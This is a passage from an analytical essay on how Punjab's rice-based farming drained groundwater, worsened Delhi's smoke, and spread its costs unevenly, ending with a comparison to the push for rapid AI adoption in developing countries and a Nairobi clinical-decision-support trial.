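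Finally, a farmer who switches alone fares worse than one who switches when everybody else does. Mills and traders set up only where a region grows a lot of a crop, so hardly any will come for a few fields of maize. Punjab tried to supply the missing buyers in October 2002 with a contract-farming programme, in which a state company provided seed and promised to buy the harvest. The programme began with over 11,000 hectares and was meant to reach a million in five years. Bad weather and poor seed ruined almost the whole maize crop, and none of the companies involved bought any maize.

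### Why governments kept buying rice

The central government needs Punjab's grain for the ration shops that sell cheap food to the poor. Punjab supplied over a fifth of the rice the government bought in 2021-22 and about half of the wheat it bought in 2022.

The central government's interest in other crops has depended on its grain stocks, so a good argument for moving away from rice has lasted only until the next shortage, even though an aquifer takes decades to empty. *Crop diversification and Punjab* (2012), an unsigned article that appears to be Johl's own, says that Punjab set up the first committee because of a rice glut in 1985, when full granaries had made the central government slow to buy. Several droughts and a change of government followed, and nobody acted on the committee's report. By the end of the 1990s stocks had passed 65 million tonnes, and the second committee followed.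 India exported 35 million tonnes of grain in the five years to September 2005, mostly at a loss, and then imported five million tonnes of wheat the next year.

Responsibility is also split between the central government, which sets support prices and pays for the fertiliser subsidy, and the state, which pays for electricity and canals. According to the World Bank's *Revitalizing Punjab's Agriculture* (2003), the state wanted less rice grown to protect its water, but political pressure made it lobby Delhi every year for higher wheat and rice prices. Grain sales also brought in market fees and taxes worth 4.7% of the state's farm output in 2001-02. By 1987 Johl was chairing the commission that advises on support prices, as the agriculture minister told the Lok Sabha that year. Even so, wheat and rice prices rose faster than production costs in the 1990s.

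Electoral politics has also stood in the way of change. In July 2020 a panel of economists under Montek Singh Ahluwalia, a former deputy head of the national Planning Commission, advised Punjab to cut back free electricity for farmers and to take a million hectares out of rice within six or seven years. Chief Minister Amarinder Singh, who had appointed the panel and faced an election, promised that free power would continue as long as he was in office. The economist S. S. Gill told The Wire that whoever ended free power would be voted out.

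Indonesia's 1986 pesticide ban was easier than moving Punjab's farmers out of rice, because Indonesian farmers lost little by spraying less. Punjab's farmers would lose real income by leaving rice, and they could vote out a government that forced them to.

### The 2009 law

In 2009, after a first order in 2008, Punjab passed a law forbidding farmers to sow rice nurseries before 10 May or transplant the seedlings before 10 June. It was the state's one strong measure, and it left both rice growing and free electricity in place. Haryana passed a nearly identical law with dates five days later. Offenders risked a fine of ₹10,000 per hectare, a power cut or the destruction of their crop, according to Kishore, Roy and colleagues in *Regulation and Policy Response to Groundwater Preservation in India*. Because less water evaporates once the monsoon approaches, the law was expected to save water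 without reducing the rice harvest. The World Bank had suggested a higher electricity tariff in May for the same purpose, but that would have required meters.

Planting rice later also meant harvesting it later, so farmers now had only about 10 to 15 days to clear the straw and prepare the field for wheat, which yields less if sown late. Burning the straw is the quickest and cheapest way to clear it. About 90% of farmers in a survey that *Structural transformation and environmental externalities* (2022) cites burned straw after rice, but only 11% did so after wheat, when they had more time. Burning is illegal and destroys about 80% of the nitrogen in the straw.

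### Smoke over Delhi

In 2019, Balwinder-Singh, a crop scientist at CIMMYT, and colleagues linked the water laws to Delhi's smog. Farmers had burned much of their straw in October, but after the laws they burned it over a shorter period, mostly in November, when cool, still air traps smoke near the ground. Peak fire intensity rose by 39%, according to CGIAR's *Groundwater conservation policies help fuel air pollution crisis in northwestern India* (2019), and the team estimated that fine particles in Delhi's November air increased by 29%.

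Later researchers have confirmed the delay but differ on how much harm it did. Kant, Chauhan and colleagues (2022), in *Long term influence of groundwater preservation policy on stubble burning*, found from satellite images that after 2010 the autumn peak in fires came 10 to 12 days later, with 21% more fires. They also report 23 to 26% more fine particles around Delhi, but that figure compares the burning season with the rest of the year, so it doesn't support the 2019 result. Their comparison with the years before 2010 shows 17.5% more fine particles in Delhi, but the records before 2011 have gaps, and the rise includes the effects of other changes in those years.

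*Unintended Consequences of Indian Groundwater Preservation Law on Crop Residue Burning* (Agarwala, Bhattacharjee and Dasgupta, 2021) separates the law's effect from other changes by comparing fires from 2003 to 2018 in 109 constituencies on either side of the borders that Punjab and Haryana share with three states without such a law. After 2009, burning in October and November rose by 19 to 47% more on the side with the law, depending on which other factors were controlled for. Burning after the wheat harvest, which the law should not affect, showed no clear change. The comparison also found no effect when the law was assumed to have started in 2005 or 2006, which suggests that the two sides were not already drifting apart. However, Punjab and Haryana had always burned far more straw than their neighbours, so the neighbours are an imperfect guide to what would have happened without the law.

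To isolate the effect of the fires' changed timing, Tianjia Liu and colleagues modelled where the smoke went from 2008 to 2019, then reran the model with the fires on their old dates. On those dates, cities near and downwind of the fires, including Delhi, would have had 11 to 21% less pollution from smoke, according to Harvard SEAS's *How a policy to address a groundwater shortage inadvertently increase air pollution*.

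The 29% figure covers all of Delhi's fine particles, while Liu's covers only smoke. If smoke made up between a fifth and a half of the particles, 11 to 21% less smoke would mean about 2 to 10% less fine-particle pollution overall. The extra burning that Agarwala and colleagues found would add to this effect, but the total approaches 29% only if every estimate is at the top of its range. The law probably made Delhi's air worse, but by less than the first study suggested.

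The smoke was also avoidable. The official count of rice-straw fires in Punjab fell from 71,304 in 2021 to 9,655 in 2024, according to *Decadal Analysis of Delhi's Air Pollution Crisis* (2025), even though the planting law stayed in force. By October 2023 Punjab had more than 117,000 machines for dealing with straw, most of them subsidised. The fire count may overstate the improvement, since satellites miss fires lit after they pass overhead.

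### Whether the law saved water

The law covered all of Punjab at once, so nobody can compare districts with and without it. *Role of public policy in sustaining groundwater* (Sharma, Sidana and colleagues, 2021) compares the ten districts that grew the most rice with the other ten. After 2009 the water table in the rice districts sank 1.48 metres further than in the others. Across the state it fell by 0.36 metres a year in the decade before the law and by 0.46 metres a year afterwards.

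The study partly attributes this to low rainfall, but its own figures average 435 millimetres a year before the law and 449 after it. A better explanation is that the rice area grew by 12% between 2009 and 2018 and the number of electric tubewells by 32%. The law controlled when farmers planted rice but gave them no reason to plant less. Kishore and colleagues point out that the growth in rice area also spoils the comparison, because the area was itself changing in response to policy. They found that farmers in Punjab and Haryana still pumped about 988 cubic metres per hectare a year more than natural recharge replaced.

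Kant and colleagues found that groundwater improved briefly between 2010 and 2013, then declined faster. This helps explain why evaluations disagree, since some favourable ones covered only the first two or three years. Agarwala and colleagues relied on one of these when they recommended keeping the law. Their advice may still be right. Rice planted in June probably loses less water per hectare, and without the law the water table might have fallen faster still, though no study has measured how much faster.

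Liu's team suggested a compromise in which districts in western Punjab that pump little groundwater could plant earlier, which would spread out the burning while using little extra water.

### Meters and cash for free power

Meters would make farmers pay for the water they pump, or at least for the electricity they use to pump it. A 2003 national law called for a meter on every electricity connection within two years. Punjab was then charging farmers a flat fee for power, but it later made power free again instead of charging by the meter. In 2017 the state's farmers' commission proposed ending free power for medium and large farmers and giving the money to farmers who switched crops, but the government did not act on the proposal. By 2022-23 free power was costing ₹72 billion a year.

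Johl proposed giving farmers the subsidy as cash instead. The state would pay it by the acre, up to 25 acres, and charge for electricity. A subsidy of ₹72 billion over roughly four million hectares of farmland comes to about ₹18,000 per hectare. A farmer who stopped growing rice would still receive the cash but use much less power. By ICRIER's figures, a hectare of pulses needs ₹18,932 less in power subsidy than a hectare of rice, so switching would be worth that much more than it is now, or about half of the ₹37,000 gap. Small farmers without a tubewell, who now get nothing, would gain too. In 2003 the World Bank found that small and marginal farmers were 36% of Punjab's farmers but received only 6% of the power subsidy.

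Farmers' unions object that people already in debt can't take on an electricity bill. Farmers would also have to trust every future government to keep paying the cash once the meters were in place, and a government short of money could cut the payments more quietly than it could end free power.

A pilot scheme called *Pani Bachao, Paisa Kamao* ("save water, earn money") avoided this problem by paying farmers for power they did not use and charging them nothing. Between June 2018 and July 2019 it paid ₹1.57 million to more than 200 farmers, an average of under ₹8,000 each. The state then extended it to 250 power lines serving farms. Payments of this size can reward a farmer for switching off the pump sooner, but they are far too small to replace the income from a rice crop.

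### The farm laws of 2020

In September 2020 the central government pushed three laws through parliament. The first let private traders buy crops outside the state-run markets without paying state fees. The second restricted the government's power to limit traders' stocks, and the third set rules for contract farming. The laws resembled advice the World Bank gave Punjab in 2003, when it argued that private markets would attract buyers for fruit, vegetables and other crops. None of the laws mentioned groundwater or abolished the support price.

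Farmers in Punjab expected the support price to weaken anyway. If private buyers paid no fees, trade would leave the state markets, which would lose their income, and the government would have less reason and less ability to buy there. The contract-farming law also kept disputes out of the ordinary courts, which mattered to a family with two hectares dealing with a large company. Gian Singh, a retired economics professor, cited Bihar, which had already abolished its regulated markets, as a warning. In Scientific American, the union leader Balbir Singh Rajewal said that farmers opposed the new system because it was worse than the old one, not because they thought the old one was fair.

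Tens of thousands of farmers marched on Delhi in late November 2020 and camped at its borders for a year. They demanded the repeal of three new farm laws and a legal guarantee of the support price on every sale. In November 2021 the government gave in on the laws, and parliament repealed all three.

The protesters' second demand could have helped Punjab's water, because a guaranteed price for maize and pulses would remove much of the risk of switching from rice. Johl wanted the state to buy those crops too. Ashok Gulati, an ICRIER economist on the 2020 panel, disagreed, arguing that the country already had more grain than it could store and that new crops had to find their own markets. A guarantee for every crop would be very expensive if farmers grew more than people wanted to buy. But without one, Punjab's farmers would bear the whole risk of a change that mainly benefits others, and the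 maize prices of 2020 show how large that risk is.

### The case for staying with rice

Shergill made the fullest argument against diversification in the mid-2000s. He thought commercial farms have to specialise, so Punjab's real choice was between wheat and rice and some other pair of crops grown on the same scale. He considered no other pair nearly as good, because he estimated that pulses or oilseeds would earn less than half as much, and wheat and rice had never failed completely in forty years. Vegetables and fruit have such small markets that a slightly larger harvest can make prices collapse. They also need more labour, whereas he believed farm incomes would grow only if people left farming and the rest worked larger holdings.

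He did not accept that a falling water table is bad in itself. When farmers took up rice, he wrote, almost half of Punjab's land was waterlogged, and pumping had made it usable. The right depth was the one at which the cost of pumping a little more water equals the value of the extra crop it grows, and nobody had calculated it. If the water table was too low, the state could limit the number and spacing of tubewells and the hours of electricity, which would cost farmers less than giving up rice.

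His economics is sound on the first point, but farmers who pay nothing for electricity have no reason to stop at the best depth. Punjab has not adopted the limits on wells either. The World Bank noted in 2003 that a groundwater bill had been in draft since 1998, and PANJ's *Punjab's Ailing Groundwater Governance* attributes its failure to farmers' resistance.

Shergill also proposed a way to shrink the rice area slowly. The state would freeze the tonnage it buys from each farmer, and as yields improved, farmers would fill their quotas from less land. Nobody would lose income. But if yields rose by 1% a year, removing a million hectares from rice this way would take nearly forty years. The unions share his main premise but do not oppose all change. Jagmohan Singh of the Bharatiya Kisan Union told The Wire that his union supported diversification, but that no one in the region would buy the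 other crops.

### Paying farmers to leave

Governments have mostly tried to buy their way out with payments per hectare.

| Scheme | Payment per hectare | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johl's proposal, 2002 | ₹12,500 a year | Never paid | World Bank |
| Haryana, from 2020 | ₹17,500 | 25,600 hectares in 2020 and 20,752 in 2021 | ICRIER |
| Punjab, 2024-25 | ₹17,500, once | ₹8.5 million spent | ICRIER |
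| Haryana, 2026-27 | ₹25,000 | Announced in the 2026 budget | ICRIER |
| ICRIER's proposal, 2026 | ₹35,000 a year for five years | Proposal only | ICRIER |

Johl's committee expected its plan to pay for itself, because the central government would save about ₹50 billion by not buying grain from the million hectares. The World Bank doubted that ₹12,500 was enough to move much land, and worried that the payment would become another permanent subsidy. The plan was never carried out. Johl says that the finance ministry in Delhi released the money to the agriculture ministry, where it stayed because nobody from Punjab pursued it. He blames hostile state officials and says that the cabinet never discussed his report, though the chief minister had twice promised that it would.

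Punjab's latest scheme did little better. The state budgeted ₹5 billion for it in 2024-25, cut this to ₹400 million during the year and spent ₹8.5 million, enough for fewer than 500 hectares. The single payment of ₹17,500 covers less than half of one year's lost income, so few farmers had reason to apply. Haryana spent its money, but its rice area still grew from 1.28 million hectares in 2021-22 to 1.7 million in 2025-26, an increase about twenty times the area that farmers took out of rice under its scheme in 2021.

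Reform economists conclude that the payments were too small and too short-lived. Their strongest argument is that a large payment would cost almost nothing extra. When a Punjab farmer replaces a hectare of rice with pulses, the central government saves ₹15,263 a year in fertiliser subsidy and the state saves ₹18,932 in power subsidy. The total, ₹34,195, is nearly the ₹35,000 that ICRIER wants to pay and close to what the farmer loses by switching. Governments could therefore support the same farmers for about the same money, without the pumping that rice requires.

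Paying farmers to switch saves the government money only on land that would otherwise have stayed in rice. The payments would stop after five years, and farmers would go back to rice unless pulses and oilseeds had become much more productive. ICRIER therefore wants heavy spending on crop research. It also wants the state to buy more of these crops, so the economists have moved closer to the unions' position. The government bought about 6% of India's pulses in 2023-24 and roughly a third of its rice in 2024-25.

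In 2025 the central government set a national goal of taking five million hectares out of rice while growing ten million tonnes more rice on the rest. ICRIER thinks Punjab and Haryana should provide 0.8 to 1.5 million of those hectares. But the government's pulses programme would expand Punjab's pulses area by only 30,000 hectares, from 37,000 in 2024-25 to 67,000 in 2030-31. That increase equals about 1% of the state's rice area.

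## Who paid the delayed costs

Punjab's farmers had the same reasons for growing rice, but the falling water table cost some of them far more than others. Cheap centrifugal pumps work only where the water lies within roughly ten metres of the surface. About 80% of the state's official observation wells were within that limit in 1980, but only 35% were by 2013, according to Srivastava, Chand and colleagues (2017) in *Revisiting groundwater depletion and its implications on farm economics in Punjab, India*. Where the water lay below that depth, farmers needed a submersible pump and often a deeper well.

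Srivastava's team used a government survey of 300 Punjab farmers from 2008 to 2011 to work out how many rupees a cubic metre of groundwater cost them. That cost includes wear on the well and pump, interest on the investment and running costs.

| Water depth | Farms under 1 hectare | 1–2 hectares | 2–4 hectares | 4–6 hectares | 6 hectares or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 metres | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
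| 10–15 metres | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Over 15 metres | 1.21 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.35 |

Small farmers pay more for groundwater because they spread the cost of a pump over less land. The smallest farms had equipment worth about ₹35,000 per well, and each well watered 0.93 hectares on average. The largest farms had equipment worth ₹51,000 per well, but each well watered 4.33 hectares, so they spent less than a third as much per hectare. A hectare of rice takes an estimated 12,150 cubic metres of pumped groundwater. Where the water was deepest, that water cost the smallest farmers about ₹14,700 and the largest about ₹4,250. The difference is over a quarter of the ₹39,306 that an average farmer earned from a hectare of rice after running costs.

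The table compares different farmers in the same few years, so it doesn't show what happened to any one farmer as the water level fell. Splitting 300 farmers into fifteen groups also makes each figure rough, but the gap between small and large farms is too wide and consistent for that imprecision to explain it.

Farmers with under a hectare could have saved money by buying water from a neighbour at ₹0.70 a cubic metre instead of pumping it themselves at ₹0.98. Few did, because the supply was unreliable and Punjab forbids farmers to sell water pumped with free electricity. Elsewhere in South Asia, which has at least 30 million tubewells, owners often sell water to farmers who can't afford a well (Balasubramanya 2026, *Groundwater, Energy, and Poverty*).

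### Who received the free power

The state subsidises electricity for pumping, so farmers with more land and more rice receive more of the subsidy. In 2008–11 it came to about ₹5,100 per hectare of rice. A farmer with six hectares of rice received about ₹30,500, and one without a tubewell received nothing. The subsidy was also worth more to farmers with better pumps, at ₹0.63 per cubic metre of water for submersible pumps and ₹0.29 for electric centrifugal ones. This fits the World Bank's 2003 finding that very little of the power subsidy reached small farmers.

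According to a study of Punjab villages summarised by India Water Portal, poor farmers who could not afford deeper wells lost both their water and the benefit of free electricity. Large landowners became "water lords", and some smallholders ended up as landless labourers. This was not yet typical around 2010, when about 96% of the small and marginal farmers in Srivastava's sample still had their own pumps, although the sample included only working farmers and so missed those who had already given up farming.

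### What happens when a well fails

Cheap pumps work only where water lies within about eight metres of the surface, so economists can measure the value of access to water by comparing villages just either side of that depth, which should otherwise be much alike. *Wells, Water, and Welfare* (Sekhri 2014) made this comparison in Uttar Pradesh, south-east of Punjab and Haryana. Poverty was 9 to 10% higher where the water was too deep for cheap pumps, and disputes over irrigation water were about 25% more common. *Watering the Seeds of the Rural Economy* (Boudot-Reddy and Butler 2024) used the same limit and also found that access to groundwater significantly improved farming.

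Sekhri's result supports conserving groundwater, but not abruptly. Writing for the Darden School of Business, she warned that simply cutting off access in response to depletion would make poor villages poorer. A limit on wells that protects existing owners would have a similar effect on farmers who never had a well.

*Way Down in the Hole* (Blakeslee, Fishman and Srinivasan, 2020) follows the consequences within families in eastern Karnataka, in southern India, where water collects in scattered cracks in hard rock. Nobody can see the cracks from the surface, so one farmer's well may last for decades while a neighbour's soon dries up. The researchers lowered cameras into about 450 wells in one group of villages and confirmed that wells crossing more cracks were less likely to fail.

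A 2016 survey covered 1,408 landowning households, 893 of which had drilled at least one well. About 62% of the first wells had failed. The researchers compared families whose first well had failed with families in the same village whose first well had survived, allowing for the year of drilling. They used the first well because richer, better-educated and higher-caste families drill more wells, so a comparison based on who has water now would partly measure wealth.

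| Household outcome | First well still working | Change when it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly farm income | ₹59,100 | −₹14,100 |
| Yearly income from other work | ₹21,900 | +₹12,200 |
| Total yearly income | ₹81,000 | −₹1,900 (could be chance) |
| Assets other than land | ₹277,600 | −₹67,500 |
| Debt | ₹92,700 | +₹55,700 |
| Children aged 12–18 in school | 82% | −11 points |
| Children aged 12–18 in paid work | 13% | +7 points |

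Families replaced most of the lost farm income by working elsewhere, but they still ended up poorer. Much of the lost wealth was gold, which rural families sell in hard times. The extra debt was concentrated among those who drilled again. Fewer than a quarter of farmers planned to try another well, mostly because of the cost, which was typically more than two years' cash income.

Replacing lost farm income also depended on nearby jobs. Total income rose by an estimated ₹22,000 after a well failed where companies with at least 15 employees provided more than about 170 jobs within five kilometres, and fell by an estimated ₹20,700 where they provided fewer. Each figure is imprecise, but the difference is clear. Younger children's school enrolment rose after a failure, mainly in the places with more jobs, perhaps because parents were preparing them for work off the farm.

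Karnataka's experience only partly applies to Punjab. Punjab's aquifer is mostly deep sand, so a farmer who drills further can usually find water, but pays for a series of bigger pumps and deeper wells. Karnataka had also been through a long drought, so the Green Revolution did not cause all of its well failures. The survey also left out landless labourers, who faced more competition for work as more members of families with failed wells took jobs on other people's farms.

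In Punjab, Kaur and colleagues link growing debt and farmer suicides to stagnating incomes since the 1980s and the rising cost of seed, fertiliser, chemicals and machinery. Small and marginal farmers were the most exposed. Deeper wells added to those costs, but Kaur and colleagues do not give the wells' share separately.

### Babies conceived in the fertiliser season

Fertiliser that crops don't absorb can reach rivers and wells. Brainerd and Menon (2014), in *Seasonal effects of water quality*, used the farming calendar to test whether this harms babies. Farmers apply fertiliser early in the growing season, which varies by crop. Farmers in northern states sow wheat from November, while those in the south and east plant most of their rice between June and August. Babies conceived in the same month in different states can therefore start life with different amounts of fertiliser in the local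 water.

The study focused on the month of conception because nitrates may cross the placenta early in pregnancy. It used government water records from 1978 to 2005, which covered seven fertiliser ingredients, to calculate the share of the seven that exceeded American drinking-water limits in each state and month. It then matched these shares to births recorded in three national health surveys between 1992 and 2006.

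A simple comparison could mislead because officials may have put monitoring stations where the water was worst. The study therefore used only the differences in pollution predicted by how much rice and wheat each state grew and when its farmers sowed them. A 10% rise in the pollution measure was associated with 4.6% more infant deaths and 6.2% more deaths in the first month. At the sample's average infant mortality, that is three or four extra infant deaths per 1,000 births. Surviving children were slightly lighter for their age.

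Mothers with no schooling bore most of the harm. The water pollution's effect on deaths in the first month of life was more than two and a half times as large for their babies as for those of educated mothers. The authors think educated mothers may be more likely to filter or chlorinate water. The effect was only a little larger in the countryside than in towns, which is consistent with the pollution travelling downstream.

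The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The pollution figures describe whole states, and the simple comparison without the sowing calendar found almost no effect. The paper attributes this to poor measurement, which tends to hide real effects. However, controlling for malaria and tuberculosis roughly halved the estimate for infant deaths, though with a smaller sample. The paper's measure of fertiliser in water rose by 56% between 1992 and 2005. Taken literally, the estimate implies that this rise alone increased infant deaths by around a quarter, which is a lot to attribute to one pollutant.

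These deaths are consistent with the finding by Bharadwaj and colleagues that the new crops reduced infant mortality overall. A family could benefit from better harvests and still lose a baby to contaminated water. Rural families and less-educated mothers were prominent in both results, so the households with the most to gain from the grain also had the most to lose from the fertiliser.

### Adults who grew up on the new grain

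Before 1966 many Indians ate mostly millet, sorghum and barley. Sheetal Sekhri said in an interview for the American Economic Association's *Agricultural productivity and chronic disease* (2024) that white rice and wheat then replaced much of these grains. Sekhri and her co-author Gauri Kartini Shastry studied whether the change made people ill decades later.

*The Curse of Plenty* (Sekhri and Shastry, 2024) compares diabetes among men born before and after 1966, when the new seeds arrived, in districts with a lot of groundwater and districts with little. The seeds spread fastest where groundwater was plentiful, so if diabetes rose more between the two generations in those districts, the new crops are a likely cause. In most of the paper's estimates, diabetes rose one to four percentage points more in the water-rich districts. Data from 1999–2000 also show that the later-born men in these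 districts belonged to households eating about 77 more calories a day per adult, 46 of them from carbohydrates.

The evidence is less firm than the paper's title suggests. Sekhri and Shastry found no effect on women, which Sekhri thinks may be because women tend to develop diabetes after menopause and those in the data were still too young. They first found the effect in the 2004–05 round of a national survey. In the 2011–12 round, the estimate was 1.4 points and the true effect could easily have been zero, although the survey covered most of the same men, who were by then older and more likely to be diabetic. Among men from rural families, the effect was concentrated in households that ate mainly rice, but that pattern was no longer clear when they compared only men born in the same year and district.

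The paper *From Blessing to Burden* uses climate to predict which districts stood to gain most from the new wheat and rice. Those districts then grew fewer lentils and less millet, and had less protein and fewer micronutrients available. People who spent their early childhood there during the change were shorter and more often had metabolic syndrome, a combination of conditions such as high blood pressure and high blood sugar. The protein finding seems to conflict with Sekhri and Shastry's food data, which show slightly more protein in the diet. A district can buy the lentils it no longer grows, so its harvest may not reflect what its families eat.

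Gawai, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in a draft paper, *Effect of Early Life Exposure to the Green Revolution on Aging Outcomes*. They combined a survey of people aged 45 and over with the share of land under HYVs in each person's birth district. People exposed around birth had no more chronic conditions than others. Those from disadvantaged groups or rural areas did better on tests of memory and thinking, partly because they had stayed longer in school. But the count of chronic conditions covers eight, including cancer and arthritis, so a rise in diabetes alone might not show up.

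Other explanations for the rise of diabetes in India do not depend on the new seeds. *Economic Development, the Nutrition Trap and Metabolic Disease* (Luke, Munshi and colleagues, 2021) links the spread of diabetes, and the malnutrition that persists alongside it, to economic development more generally. The Green Revolution probably contributed through diet, but nobody has shown that it caused most of the increase.

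Poor families had little control over this change in diet. They could fill up on subsidised grain from the ration shops but had to buy lentils at the market price.

### Rain-fed regions, the downwind and the unborn

When wells failed, farmers outside the irrigated districts lost less than Punjab's smallholders, since many had no well. Their main loss was missing out on public money. Srivastava and colleagues report that in 2013–14 Punjab had 5.2% of India's foodgrain land and 10.9% of its output, but supplied 33.8% of the grain that public agencies bought. The agencies were thus about four times as likely to buy a tonne grown in Punjab as a tonne grown elsewhere. A farmer in a dry district with grain to sell had to compete with Punjab's harvest in the open market, usually without the guaranteed price. That competition benefited neighbours who bought more food than they sold.

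The 2009 planting law pushed the burning of rice straw into the worst weeks of the year, and people in Delhi and other cities downwind breathed the smoke. Some of the farmers blamed for the smoke have suffered from it too. Quartz interviewed Manpreet Romana, who left Delhi for the family village in Faridkot, in southern Punjab, partly to escape the air. Romana doesn't burn straw. Romana complained that the government decides when farmers sow and harvest, and consults "everyone except farmers" about burning.

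Future farmers will have to pump water from greater depths, and Srivastava's figures show that this hurts the smallest farms most. The state may keep paying for the electricity, but that moves part of the cost to future taxpayers.

### Who gained

Bigger harvests helped people who bought their food, especially poor people, who spend much of their income on it. Gawai and colleagues quote Prabhu Pingali's estimate that each 1% rise in output per hectare cut poverty by 0.4% in the short run and 1.9% in the long run. Landless labourers gained as buyers and often as workers. Moscona found that the new crops raised farm wages and created farm jobs in India. Tenants did much worse when landlords evicted them to farm the land themselves.

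Middle-ranking landowners also gained political power. In *Growing Democracy*, an essay defending the Green Revolution, Bandyopadhyay reports that members with a background in farming made up about 22% of the Lok Sabha in 1952–57 and nearly half in 1998–99. Self-described landlords, common in the 1950s, had disappeared by the 1980s. Some may have begun to call themselves farmers, but the rise of new parties also supports the claim that power shifted. Landowning castes that had been outside the national leadership, such as the Jat Sikhs of Punjab and the Yadavs of Uttar Pradesh, came to lead state governments.

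The new leaders won support across the villages by campaigning for subsidies and higher crop prices. Bandyopadhyay argues that small farmers benefited too, because guaranteed prices protected them from speculators and moneylenders. But larger farmers gained much more, and the gap between landowners and Dalit labourers widened. In several northern states, landowning castes kept armed militias to control the people who worked their fields.

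### Who had a say

| Benefit | Delayed cost | Harm under way | Evidence | Who bore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water on demand for two crops | Dry wells, bigger pumps, debt | 1990s | 2014 to 2020 | Small farmers above all |
| Protection against insects, often slight | Poisoning | 1970s | 1987 | Farmers and labourers who sprayed |
| Higher yields from fertiliser | Infant deaths from polluted water | By the 1990s | 2014 | Babies of mothers with no schooling |
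| Cheap, plentiful rice and wheat | Diabetes, less varied diets | By 2004–05 | 2024 | Men born after 1966; poor households |
| Grain for the cities | Straw smoke | After 2009 | 2019 | People in Delhi and other places downwind |
| Guaranteed prices and cheap inputs | Little public support for dry districts | From 1966 | Foreseen in 1965 | Rain-fed farmers |
| Large harvests since the 1970s | Less groundwater | Continuing | 1980s onwards | Future farmers and taxpayers |

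Punjab's larger farmers had the most influence and gained the most, and they can still afford deeper wells. Smaller farmers voted, joined the same unions and supported free power, so they had some say over the policy that now costs them the most per hectare. Their choice was reasonable, because free power helped them at once and a small farmer who turned it down alone would not have saved the aquifer. The unions had less reason to demand cheap shared wells, which would have suited small farms better. Public and community wells made up only 0.31% of Punjab's total in the latest census that Srivastava's team could use.

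Other groups had almost no influence. Indonesian farmers who needed credit had to take the insecticide with it. Women made up more than half of India's farm workforce, according to Brainerd and Menon, but mothers with no schooling could hardly have objected to a danger that researchers first measured decades later. Members of parliament from dry districts objected in 1965 but lost.

The people harmed had often benefited too. The men who may have developed diabetes because of the new diet had eaten better as children, and some might not have survived infancy without it. People in Delhi ate Punjab's wheat for decades before they breathed more smoke from Punjab, but they could not vote for the legislature that passed the planting law. For groups like these, the main criticism of the policy is that governments were slow to look for the harm and reduce it.

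Future farmers are in a weaker position because they have no vote and cannot bargain. They do inherit schooling, roads and any savings their parents made from the harvests. These would compensate them for the lost water if families and governments had invested enough of the gains in work that needs less water. When their wells dried up, the Karnataka families lost far less income where there were other jobs nearby, but some of their teenagers had already left school to take those jobs.

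## The case for adopting AI quickly for development, 2023 to 2026

Supporters of using AI in poorer countries for health care, schooling, farm advice and other development goals now make a milder version of Subramaniam's 1965 case for importing fertiliser to prevent starvation. They say each year of delay means more deaths and less learning, and that countries that wait will fall further behind.

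The fullest statement of this case is the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), published in August. In the foreword, Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, writes that AI has thrown developing economies "a lifeline they should grasp before it slips away". Gill cites the Industrial Revolution as a warning. Britain was about four times as rich per person as India when the revolution began, and ten times as rich by the end of the 20th century. The foreword does not mention the Green Revolution, which is a closer parallel because poor countries adopted its technology within a few years.

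AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies did. The steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries and the internet about 20, but middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. "They must hurry", Gill said of developing economies in the World Bank's 2026 press release *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth*. One reason to hurry is that developers are openly releasing a shrinking share of notable models, so poorer countries may find it harder to adapt new models later.

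Political leaders spoke in similar terms at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Prime Minister Narendra Modi compared AI to the first fire, the first writing and the first wireless signals, according to PMIndia's *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The summit's declaration called AI "an inflection point". Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports that 89 countries and the EU endorsed the declaration. The newsletter article *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the meeting as a shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading the benefits.

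### Too few doctors, teachers and farm advisers

The case for adopting AI quickly rests on real shortages of trained professionals. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Low-income countries have 910 radiologists in total. The FAO recommends one farm adviser for every 500 to 2,000 rural people, but India has about one for every 5,000 farmers. Nearly 90% of ten-year-olds in sub-Saharan Africa cannot read a simple text. Training enough professionals could take generations, and the World Bank hopes AI can do in a decade what might otherwise take a century.

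Many patients who reach a clinic still get poor care. In low- and middle-income countries, about 60% of deaths from treatable conditions are among people who had already reached the health system. Gavi's *How adaptive AI is helping stretched health systems do more with less*, a World Economic Forum article from December 2026, calls poor-quality care these systems' deadliest gap. If so, a tool that helps existing staff make fewer mistakes could save lives without waiting for new doctors.

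The fear of falling behind is a weaker reason for haste than famine was. In 1966 India's food minister could name the month when grain stocks would run out, but nobody can give a comparable deadline for adopting AI. A country that starts later may also get better models at a lower price.

### A second opinion in Nairobi

Penda Health, a private company, runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi and records over 1,000 visits a day. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Since January 2025, a tool called AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, has checked officers' notes while they work. It shows a green light if it finds no problem and a yellow one for a moderate concern. For a serious concern it shows a red warning, which the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

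Two studies tested it. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to officers who had the tool and officers who did not. Independent doctors found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. At follow-up, 3.8% of that group's patients said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. All but one of the paper's authors worked for Penda or OpenAI.

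Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a trial in the same clinics between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. The main measure was treatment failure, such as death or symptoms that had not cleared up. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

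After the team adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, although the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other.

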